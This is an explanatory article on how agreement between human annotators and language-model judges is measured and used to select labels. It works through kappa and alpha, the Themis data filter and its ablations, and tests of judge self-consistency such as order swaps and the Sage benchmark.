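# Selecting reliable labels by agreement between human annotators and AI judges

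## Noisy ratings and what agreement between annotators measures

No formula measures the quality of most kinds of writing, so researchers who build text-generating AI systems collect ratings of their output. A person, or increasingly a language model, reads a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer and records a judgement, such as a score from 1 to 5, a preference between two answers, or a verdict of correct or incorrect. The recorded judgement is called a label, and whoever supplies it is an annotator. A language model used as an annotator is called a judge. Labels are often wrong, and annotators often contradict one another. One remedy is an agreement filter, which keeps an item only if several annotators, or several runs of one judge, give it the same or nearly the same label. How well the filter works depends on what agreement is evidence of.

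*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings of machine-written news summaries, including one about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The summary repeats itself, and one sentence ends "camera camera camera". Three experts rated its coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average was 3.3. That average could come from ratings of 3, 3 and 4, which roughly agree, or from ratings of 2, 4 and 4. In the second case, anyone who wants a single label has to decide whether the 2 is a lapse, a different reading of "coherence", a sign that the summary is hard to rate, or a considered opinion that the other two experts don't share.

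### Where the ratings come from

Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate each of 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, and gave them a written definition of each quality. Few projects are this thorough. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets, in which people choose between two chatbot answers, carry either one annotator's choice or a single label merged from several. Users of these datasets therefore cannot see where annotators disagreed.

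Pooling datasets causes further problems because they can use the same word for different qualities. For *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) gathered 58 sets of human ratings, with about half a million samples covering nine kinds of text generation. Many of the sets named a quality without defining it, so the team had to write the missing definitions from the samples and the original papers. Even with definitions, a 4 for coherence in one set doesn't measure the same thing as a 4 in another. In one story dataset, coherence means how well the sentences fit together, in another it means how much the story makes sense, and in a third it includes whether the story provides closure. For dialogue, it means that a reply follows from the conversation so far.

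Rankings may also depend on the rating scale. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) reports ratings of the same four summarisation systems on a 5-point and a 10-point scale. On news articles, the same system came first on both scales, but the systems in second and third place swapped. Their scores on the 5-point scale were very close (3.89 and 3.86), so chance may explain the swap. Annotators also vary in how carefully they work. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists fatigue and choosing labels to maximise pay among the causes of inconsistency.

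### Why annotators disagree

A slip is a label that the annotator would take back on a second look. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one day and false on another. Slips are probably common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, though some of that inconsistency must come from hard items rather than slips.

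Even careful people disagree when a criterion is unclear. For example, the experts gave the palace summary 5.0 for consistency with the source and 1.7 for fluency, because its facts were right but its sentences were broken. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers had noticed the repetition but marked the summary down for it under the wrong criterion. Better instructions can help. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that overall agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds of rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and credits fuller guidelines for the gain on relevance.

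Annotators sometimes disagree because an item is hard to rate. For *SNaC* (2022), three experienced crowd workers rated the coherence of 100 summaries of long narratives, with each summary more than 500 words long. They agreed far less than annotators of short news summaries had under a similar set-up. Each worker had to give the whole summary a single rating from 1 to 5, even if only half of it was coherent.

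Annotators also disagree because their opinions really differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators were split on 39% of the pairs in the preference dataset MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers read a sample of 50 split pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each pair. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual errors or garbled output in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, so these percentages are approximate, but most of the disagreement they saw had a sensible explanation other than carelessness.

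A single round of labels cannot separate these sources. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by their explanation. If two different labels for the same pair passed this test, both counted as legitimate readings.

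Chew and colleagues used these data to test a statistical model of labelling. In its simplest form the observed label is a sum,

*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*,

where *μ* is the item's true label, *β* the item's difficulty, *ρ* the annotator's stable tendencies (strictness, say, or a lack of medical knowledge) and *σ* passing noise such as distraction. For tasks without a single truth they add a term for each annotator's own settled reading of the item. An unclear criterion has no term of its own. It will look like a stable difference between people if each of them settles on a reading, and like noise if they waver.

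Whether errors in the same labels seemed to come mainly from hard items or from inconsistent annotators depended heavily on how the researchers defined an error. When they defined it as a departure from the consensus label, items differed in error-proneness much more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they defined it as a label that the annotator later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items).

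### Reliability and validity

A label's reliability is easy to confuse with its validity. Reliability is whether the same annotator, or a similar one, would give the item the same label again, while validity is whether the label correctly measures what it is supposed to measure.

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be no more accurate than chance. Suppose it compares two answers and always prefers the one it reads first. If it judges 100 pairs twice in the same order, it will repeat every verdict, but if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, only 50 of its verdicts will be right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports milder versions of this problem. Among the judges tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 0.95 on repeatability. Yet when every pair appeared in both orders, which should cancel out any difference in quality,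 the share of wins for one position still differed from 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

Labels can't have high validity if their reliability is low, because when an item has one correct label and a judge gives it two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, however.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between human annotators of 66% on AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, two well-known collections of comparisons between chatbot answers. Small changes in how agreement is counted can change such figures. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues report that experts comparing long research reports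 agreed on 55.0% of pairs when it counted as disagreement for one expert to choose a tie and the other to state a preference, and on 82.9% under a more lenient count. They describe the lenient count as giving half credit for such cases, but half credit could raise 55% to at most 77.5%, so the two counts must also differ in some other way.

Percent agreement also ignores luck. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two annotators who sort items into categories, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

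*κ* = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own overall proportions of labels but handed them out at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose Ann and Ben each sort 100 summaries into coherent and incoherent:

| | Ben: coherent | Ben: incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
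| Ann: coherent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ann: incoherent | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 90 items, so *P* = 0.90. Each uses "coherent" half the time, so *E* = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and *κ* = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Now suppose that nearly all the summaries are good:

| | Ben: coherent | Ben: incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: coherent | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Ann: incoherent | 5 | 0 | 5 |
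| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is still 90%, but *E* = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so *κ* = −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. Ann and Ben never marked the same summary as incoherent. A filter that kept only the items on which they agree would keep 90 summaries, all labeled "coherent", leaving no examples of incoherence to learn from.

*Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021) reports that evaluators called the text coherent in 91.67% of cases, found minor errors in 6.67% and found major errors in 1.67%. Two people drawing labels at random in those proportions would agree about 84.5% of the time. The chance-corrected agreement was low, which the paper attributes to the imbalance between categories. A low coefficient here does not necessarily mean that the annotators were careless, because there were few bad texts on which they could have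 shown skill.

Raw agreement and kappa can also differ for reasons other than the correction for chance. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement with humans on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. However, their raw figure leaves out the items that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, and this probably explains much of the gap. They describe the labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, so chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement on all items would give a kappa of roughly 0.78. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner and the order is random, their best raw score of 95.6% goes with a kappa of 0.90, close to the value the formula gives.

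Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to missing ratings and to numerical scales, on which 2 against 4 should count as a bigger disagreement than 4 against 5. For ratings on such a scale,

*α* = 1 − *W* / *T*,

where *W* is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item and *T* is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool. Take three summaries with ratings of 2, 4, 4, then 5, 5, 4, then 1, 2, 1. The nine within-item pairs have squared differences that add up to 12, so *W* = 1.33. Across all 36 pairs in the pool the average is 5.22, and *α* = 0.74. Delete the third summary, the one that everybody disliked, and *α* falls to 0.31 although nobody has changed a rating. Alpha, like kappa, depends on the mix of items as well as on the people.

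Alpha is no better than kappa as a sign of validity. In *SummEval*, alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round, so a project that chose annotators by their agreement with one another would have chosen the crowd. But the crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so at least one group was measuring something other than the intended qualities. Fabbri and colleagues trusted the experts, whose scores tracked visible faults such as wrong facts and repeated words. In a second round, the experts could see one another's scores while they revisited ratings that differed greatly from the others, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the rise must reflect corrected mistakes, and some may reflect conformity, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

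### Voting, weighting and discarding

Suppose the palace summary received ratings of 2, 4 and 4. Averaging gives 3.3 and a majority vote gives 4. Both methods keep the item but hide the disagreement. They work well when errors are scattered, because the other ratings then outweigh a single mistake, but badly when the annotator who disagrees is the one who knows the subject, a danger that Xu and Jurgens raise for complex tasks.

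Weighting counts some annotators' labels more than others'. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, doesn't require known correct answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator confuses one category with another. It then uses those error rates to recompute the probable labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and says yes, while two who are right 60% of the time say no. If their errors are unrelated and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and the other two together give odds of 2.25 to 1 for no. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for yes.

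A single overall accuracy score for each annotator is crude, because a specialist may be excellent on one topic and ordinary on others. In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a neural network to estimate each annotator's reliability on each item. With both simulated and real annotators, their method recovered the correct labels better than the earlier methods they compared it with. All such models need enough labels from each person to estimate reliability, and most assume that each item has one true label.

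Discarding removes the disputed items. For example, a rule that ratings must be within one point of each other would remove the palace summary. Zhang and colleagues note that the published version of HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 of 12,000 pairs because its makers removed those with high disagreement. *Themis* also filters this way, with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as an extra annotator alongside the humans. Discarding doesn't require estimating anyone's accuracy, but it shrinks the dataset and removes the evidence of any differences of opinion among annotators.

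### Training a judge and testing one

The selected labels have two main uses, and errors affect each differently. Hu and colleagues used theirs to train a judge, a model that learns to produce ratings like those in its examples. Scattered errors partly cancel out across tens of thousands of examples, but the judge learns recurring ones. For example, if the labels consistently favour long answers, the judge will too. Such a bias can also spread to other models, because developers use judges to supply the reward signal when training them, as Feng and colleagues point out.

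In a test, the surviving labels serve as gold labels, which are treated as true when scoring a judge, so even scattered errors distort the scores. Suppose 10% of the gold labels on a set of yes-or-no items are wrong, at random. A perfect judge then scores 90%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the gold labels scores 100%, higher than the perfect judge.

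Filtering a test set by agreement should remove some wrong gold labels, but it may also remove the items that are hardest to judge. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which their experts agreed, the match between the automatic scores and the experts' preferences rose from 51.6% to 62.4%. Either cleaner labels or easier comparisons could explain this rise.

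## The three checks in the Themis filter

Themis is an 8-billion-parameter judge that Hu and colleagues built in 2024 on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. It reads a machine-written text and a definition of one quality, writes a short analysis, and ends with a rating from 1 to 5. To choose sound evaluations for training it, the team used an agreement filter that they call "multi-perspective consistency verification". The filter compares GPT-4's repeated ratings of an item with one another, compares GPT-4's usual rating with the human rating, and has GPT-4 reread its own written evaluations.

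### The corpus

Each sample in the Themis corpus is one text paired with one quality, so a summary that people rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance counts as four samples. Hu and colleagues put the total at about half a million, but their own counts for the nine tasks add up to 647,458:

| Task | Datasets | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 2 | 347,504 |
| Dialogue | 17 | 91,111 |
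| Summarisation | 10 | 61,977 |
| Grammar correction | 3 | 41,058 |
| Turning data into text | 6 | 36,548 |
| Text simplification | 8 | 27,026 |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | 18,299 |
| Story generation | 6 | 12,636 |
| Controlled generation | 4 | 11,299 |

Translation makes up 54% of the corpus, and nearly all of it comes from a single Chinese–English dataset. Stories make up 2%, even though people rated them for 17 qualities.

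If a definition that the team wrote themselves differs from what the original annotators had in mind, GPT-4 and the humans may disagree about a sample that both rated correctly.

### Self-consistency

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate each sample ten times. The prompt contains the definition, the source (an article, for instance) and the text to rate, but not the human rating, so GPT-4 cannot copy it. GPT-4 writes an analysis and then gives a rating from 1 to 5. The team set the temperature to 1, so GPT-4 chooses its words partly at random and the ten evaluations of one text can differ.

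Call the ratings *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, with *n* = 10. The consistent rating *r̂* is the most frequent value, and self-consistency is the share of runs that gave it:

*r̂* = the value *k* that maximises the number of runs with *r*ᵢ = *k*

self-consistency = (number of runs with *r*ᵢ = *r̂*) / *n*

Suppose GPT-4 rates the coherence of a story 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 5. The consistent rating is 4 and self-consistency is 7/10, or 0.7. Self-consistency does not depend on how far the other ratings are from 4. If the last three had all been 1, it would still be 0.7, although the average would drop from 3.9 to 3.1.

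In the preprint, Hu and colleagues keep a sample only if at least half of its ratings agree. The story passes, but so would some samples with very unstable ratings. If a judge picked its ten ratings at random from 1 to 5, the sample would pass about one time in six. A sample with ratings split evenly between two values would also pass, and Hu and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them.

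They justify this check by arguing that a model that keeps giving the same rating is more certain of it and therefore more likely to be right. However, certainty alone is weak evidence. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that two small judges gave very stable ratings over repeated runs but had limited agreement with people.

### Comparing GPT-4 with the human annotators

Hu and colleagues next compare the consistent rating with the human rating of the same sample, which they call "cross-validation". In statistics that term usually means testing a model on data held back from its training, so "human-model comparison" is a clearer name.

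Because the datasets use different scales, the team first convert GPT-4's rating to the human scale. If that scale runs from *L* to *H*, the natural conversion is

*r′* = *L* + (*r̂* − 1) / 4 × (*H* − *L*).

GPT-4's five possible ratings convert to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, so its rating of 4 for the story becomes 75. If the human rating is 70, the two are 5 points apart, which is the closest GPT-4 could have come.

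The conversion assumes that people and GPT-4 use their scales in the same way. If the human annotators reserve scores above 60 for exceptional stories and give this one 50, the gap becomes 25 points, a full step on GPT-4's scale, and the story looks disputed. Yet GPT-4 and the humans might rank all the stories in the same order. A correlation over the whole dataset would show that, but a filter applied to one sample at a time cannot.

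Human ratings help decide which samples Themis learns from, but it learns to produce GPT-4's evaluations, each of which ends in the consistent rating. For the story, Themis would learn to give a 4 rather than the 3.8 that corresponds to a human 70. Themis will therefore learn any bias GPT-4 has, unless that bias makes GPT-4's ratings differ noticeably from the human ones.

### Inspecting the written evaluations

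Seven of the ten evaluations of the story gave a 4, and any of them could become a training example. But the analysis before a sensible rating may still be poor. It might cite grammar errors when the quality being rated is coherence, or list serious faults and then end with a 4. Several members of the team had found in an earlier paper that language models do confuse one criterion with another.

In the third check, evaluation inspection, GPT-4 rereads the candidate evaluations with two further prompts. The first contains the definition of the quality and the analysis, and asks GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 5 how strictly the analysis keeps to that quality. The second contains the analysis and its rating, and asks how well they match. In this prompt, the rating is put into words on a five-step range from "negative" to "positive", so the story's 4 becomes "slightly positive". Both prompts call the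 analysis a "review", and neither mentions that GPT-4 wrote it.

Neither prompt includes the story, so GPT-4 can detect that an analysis strays into grammar or doesn't fit its rating, but not that it misreads the plot. For example, an analysis that praises the satisfying ending of a story that breaks off mid-sentence would pass both prompts as long as it discussed only coherence and ended with a high rating. Comparison with the human rating might still catch the mistake, since people would probably have rated the story lower. GPT-4 also wrote the evaluation, so it may miss its own mistakes even when they are of a kind these prompts can reveal.

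### From the corpus to 67,000 examples

Hu and colleagues report only one cut-off, which is one half for self-consistency. They "prioritized" samples on which the human and GPT-4 ratings were close, and evaluations that did well under both inspection prompts, but they do not state how close or how well. The guide published with their code explains how to run Themis but gives no settings for the selection. They released the corpus in February 2025, so other researchers can try their own cut-offs.

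The team probably ranked samples instead of setting fixed limits because they also had quotas to fill. They sorted the corpus into categories by task, quality and rating, and drew 100 samples from each, aiming for varied texts. Most categories had plenty of samples, so the team could pick the ones with the best agreement, but they may have had to accept weaker agreement in small categories. The same gap between human and GPT-4 ratings could then exclude a translation from a large category but not a story from a small one.

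A quota for each rating also ensures that the judge learns from bad texts, if the corpus has enough of them. An agreement filter alone can remove all the bad texts, as it did with Ann and Ben's summaries.

The final set had 67,180 training examples, but it must contain far fewer distinct samples. The team counted 93 combinations of task and quality in the corpus. With five possible ratings, that makes at most 465 categories and, at 100 samples each, 46,500 samples. The other examples must repeat a sample with a different analysis or a reworded definition, and Hu and colleagues describe doing both to add variety and fill out categories with few samples. By this estimate, at most about 7% of the corpus survived. The quotas alone would have removed most of the translation data, so this figure is not the share that passed the three checks.

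### Preference training

After Themis had learned to imitate the selected evaluations, Hu and colleagues trained it on preferences. This method takes two evaluations of the same sample and makes the model more likely to write the better one and less likely to write the worse one. The better evaluation was the one that ended in the consistent rating. For the story, an evaluation ending in 4 would count as better than one ending in 3 or 5. They used 10,000 such pairs, most of which had ratings that were far apart.

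The team also modified the standard algorithm, direct preference optimisation. Let Δ measure how much more strongly the model favours the better evaluation than it did before this round, and let *g* be the gap between the two ratings. Training minimises

−log *σ*(Δ − *g*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The standard version leaves out *g*. With *g*, the model must have a larger preference to reach the same loss when the rejected rating is further from the consistent one. If the consistent rating is 4, for example, Δ must be two points higher against a rejected rating of 1 than against a rejected rating of 3.

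Preference training therefore uses self-consistency a second time. Human ratings helped choose the samples, but GPT-4's most frequent answer alone determines which of two evaluations counts as better.

### Results

Hu and colleagues tested Themis on six sets of human ratings that they had kept out of its training. They report Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two annotators rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They identify the GPT-4 version in this comparison as GPT-4 Turbo.

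| Test set | Themis | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.553 | 0.511 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| SFHOT and SFRES (data into text) | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 0.684 | 0.637 |
| MANS (stories) | 0.551 | 0.473 |
| WMT23 (Chinese–English translation) | 0.405 | 0.437 |
| Average | 0.542 | 0.521 |

Themis also did better than GPT-4 on two tasks it wasn't trained on, answering questions at length and following instructions. Its average correlation was 0.545, compared with 0.442 for GPT-4.

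These results are from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. *OpeNLGauge* (March 2025), which presents another open judge, still described Themis as the state of the art. The scores are now more useful as evidence about how to select training data than as a guide to how well judges perform.

For that purpose the most informative results come from an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Hu and colleagues report these averages over the same six test sets:

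| Training of Themis | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Selected data, modified preference training | 0.542 |
| Selected data, standard preference training | 0.528 |
| Selected data, no preference training | 0.508 |
| All raw data | 0.493 |
| Half of the raw data | 0.478 |
| 67,000 raw samples | 0.476 |

Only the versions with preference training scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo.

### How much the filter contributed

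The full system scores 0.066 higher than the model trained on 67,000 raw samples, but part of that difference may come from preference training. Hu and colleagues don't state whether the models trained on raw data went through that stage. They probably did not, because the 67,000 raw samples are described as equal in size to the data for the first stage of training, and the preference pairs were built from the selected data. If so, the fair comparison is between the raw data and the selected data without preference training, where the gain is 0.032. The gains on the paper's two other correlation coefficients are similar, at 0.028 and 0.027.

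Without preference training, the model trained on selected data scored 0.015 higher than the model trained on the whole corpus, while using about a tenth as many examples.

Even a gain of 0.032 may not be due to the three checks, because the selected set was also balanced by quotas. A random draw of 67,000 samples from the corpus would contain roughly 36,000 translations and 1,300 story ratings. Under the quotas, stories could supply up to 8,500 distinct samples, since they have 17 qualities and five ratings. The average score gives each of the six test sets equal weight, and only one of them is translation. A balanced set would therefore probably beat a random one even without the checks. To isolate the effect of the checks, the team would have needed to train a model on samples drawn under the same quotas but without regard to agreement.

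Hu and colleagues also never removed the checks one at a time, so the ablation doesn't show which ones helped. Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence about evaluation inspection. They damaged one quality of the reference texts at a time, such as fluency, and measured how far a judge's ratings of the other qualities fell. A judge that rated each quality separately would barely change those ratings. Themis lowered them by 0.79 points on average, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 and 1.27 for Prometheus, an earlier open judge. Removing off-topic analyses from the training data may have helped, but so may the definitions the team wrote.

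The paper gives one score for each version and no margin of error, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Going from 67,000 raw samples to half the corpus, nearly five times as many, raised the score by 0.002, while going from half to the full corpus raised it by 0.015. Adding data usually helps less as the dataset grows, so this pattern suggests some noise. The choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the choice of data. With the same selected data and preference training, Llama-2-13B reached 0.500 and Mistral-7B reached 0.489.

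The experiment therefore supports the whole recipe of checks, quotas and preference training better than it supports agreement as a sign of correct labels.

### Later judges trained on filtered data

Several later projects have selected training data in similar ways, and some of their experiments isolate parts of the method that Hu and colleagues tested only together.

*Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied on a judge's agreement with itself and used no human ratings. The judge sees a question, the correct answer and several candidate answers, and picks the best and worst candidates under each of eight prompts that stress different qualities, such as completeness or coherence. A separate model then measures how similar each written judgement is to the others. The judgement most like the rest becomes the preferred example in preference training, and the least similar becomes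 the rejected one. Because the comparison covers the whole text, a judgement can score low for unusual reasoning even if it picks the same answers as the others.

The researchers measured the result indirectly, by using the judge to train question-answering models. A model based on Llama-3-8B scored an average of 65.7 with the trained judge, 63.6 with the same judge before training, and 64.2 with a judge trained to copy a stronger model. For a smaller question-answering model, the gains over the untrained judge were 0.2 and 0.8 points, depending on which judge the researchers started from. Self-agreement thus produced some useful training data, but in this case the judge was also given the correct answer.

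*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) keeps a model's written reasoning only if the verdict matches the recorded label, and the filtering stage has no counterpart to evaluation inspection. The method then picks one of the remaining examples using an automatic score for how closely the reasoning follows the source. If the first attempt at an item gives the wrong verdict, the model in training gets 32 more attempts and a helper model gets 8.

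Retries make this a much looser test than the one in Themis. Suppose a model reaches the recorded verdict on only 5% of its attempts at some item. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts matches is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If at least five of ten attempts must match, the chance of passing is less than one in 10,000. The looser rule keeps more hard items, but also more reasoning that reached the right verdict by luck.

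The most detailed evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 40 million pairs of answers with existing preference labels and selected 26 million to train reward models, which are judges that give a numerical score without a written analysis. People first verified a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and the researchers trained one reward model on those pairs alone. In the automatic stage, one of the rules kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this human-based model and with either a group of language models or the best reward model so far. About 5 million pairs passed this rule.

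Unlike the Themis team, these researchers tested human and model checks separately, though only in the first round of their process. When language models alone did the checking, with repeated runs and pooled votes, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which the researchers think may be noise. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the score from model checking by 0.9 points.

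The human advantage depended on how the annotators worked. In a further experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Those who also had written guidance for each pair raised it by 1.1 points, and those who followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2. A filter like the one in Themis takes its human ratings from existing datasets, whose annotators may have worked more like the first group.

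The project also includes a rare test of whether a filter discards wrong labels or merely difficult ones. The researchers took pairs that had failed the checks, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added them to the training data. The average score of their largest model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping labels that were mostly right would have taught the model to prefer worse answers, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong, at least by the standards of those benchmarks.

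## Agreement of one judge with itself

Self-consistency is the easiest of the Themis checks to copy because running a judge several times on the same item requires no human ratings. Repeated runs reveal random variation, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 77% of the time on a single run. Judge A's errors are random, so it has a 77% chance of being right on every item. Judge B's errors are mostly fixed. On 80% of items it is right in 95% of runs, and on the other 20% it is wrong in 95% of runs. Someone now runs each judge 11 times per item:

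| | Judge A (random errors) | Judge B (mostly fixed errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single run | 77% | 77% |
| Correct after a majority vote | 98% | 80% |
| Items on which at least 9 of 11 runs agree | 52% | 98% |
| Correct labels among those items | over 99% | 80% |

Judge B looks better on self-consistency, but voting barely improves it, and a filter that demands near-unanimous runs keeps almost all of its mistakes.

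In the extreme case, a hypothetical judge would rate stories by length alone. It would give a padded story a 5 and a tight one a 2 on every run, so it would agree with itself perfectly, but its ratings would be wrong wherever length is a poor guide to quality. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation (0.010 at most) between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers, although they used only one set of instructions.

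Differences in strictness are an example of fixed error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 above them, yet both were highly repeatable. Averaging many runs would remove only the variation between runs, which made up 7.8% of the total variance in scores. Differences in strictness made up 16.7%, and judges' differing reactions to particular essays another 14.3%. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too generous, but the 219-point gap between the two judges' averages means that at least one of them is too strict or too lenient, whatever the correct scores are.

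### Four tests of consistency

A consistency test can expose an error only if the error depends on something that the test changes.

| Test | What changes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Only the chance element | Random variation |
| Reworded prompt | The instructions | Errors that depend on phrasing |
| Swapped order | Which answer comes first | A preference for one position |
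| Scoring, then pairwise choice | The form of the judgement | A poorly calibrated scale, or a winner named without a real difference |

Random variation between runs can be large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. By that standard, the ten runs in Themis were a sensible number. However, the verdict from 50 runs is only the judge's usual answer and may be wrong.

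Rewording the prompt usually produces more disagreement than repeating it. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the human values behind chatbot answers. Two rounds with the same prompt matched more than 80% of the time, while consistency across different prompts was about 0.65 for 58 detailed values and 0.72 for ten broad ones. Some of these prompts changed the task as well as the wording, such as by asking about the values one at a time. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges by strictness changed little in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but more in English (0.56).

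Swapping the order of two answers shows whether a judge always picks the first one. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which removes most random variation. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. At higher temperatures, a verdict may change by chance, so a fair test also repeats the original order.

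Asking a judge to score two answers as well as choose between them can show that its preference is weak. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that judges often picked a winner even when their own average scores for the two answers were nearly the same.

The judge that rewards length could pass all four tests, because a longer answer is still longer after a paraphrase, a swap or a change of format. To catch it, a researcher has to change the quality of an answer and see whether the verdict changes too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), judges with high stability scored 0.945 on keeping their verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 on changing it after a small edit that should.

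### Sage

Feng and colleagues built Sage, a test that measures a judge's consistency without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which makes 19,500 verdicts. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality.

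One measure is the share of pairs on which a judge gives conflicting verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. Another is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, at least one verdict has to change. Feng and colleagues also had judges score each answer separately and checked whether the higher-scoring answer won the direct comparison.

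| | Conflicting pairs, easy / hard | Changes needed, easy / hard | Scores match choices, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% / 25.0% | 1.1 / 4.1 | 68.5% / 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% / 43.6% | 2.2 / 6.7 | 77.7% / 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% / 57.3% | 3.4 / 8.9 | 61.5% / 40.3% |
| People | 14.5% / 33.2% | 2.2 / 6.5 | not tested |

According to the abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but that figure fits only Gemini. The low match between scores and choices on the hard version is probably due largely to ties. Guessing between two answers would produce a match half the time, whereas a judge can easily give two close answers equal scores and still pick a winner when comparing them directly.

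The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. These figures therefore include disagreement between people and don't show that Gemini is more consistent than a single person.

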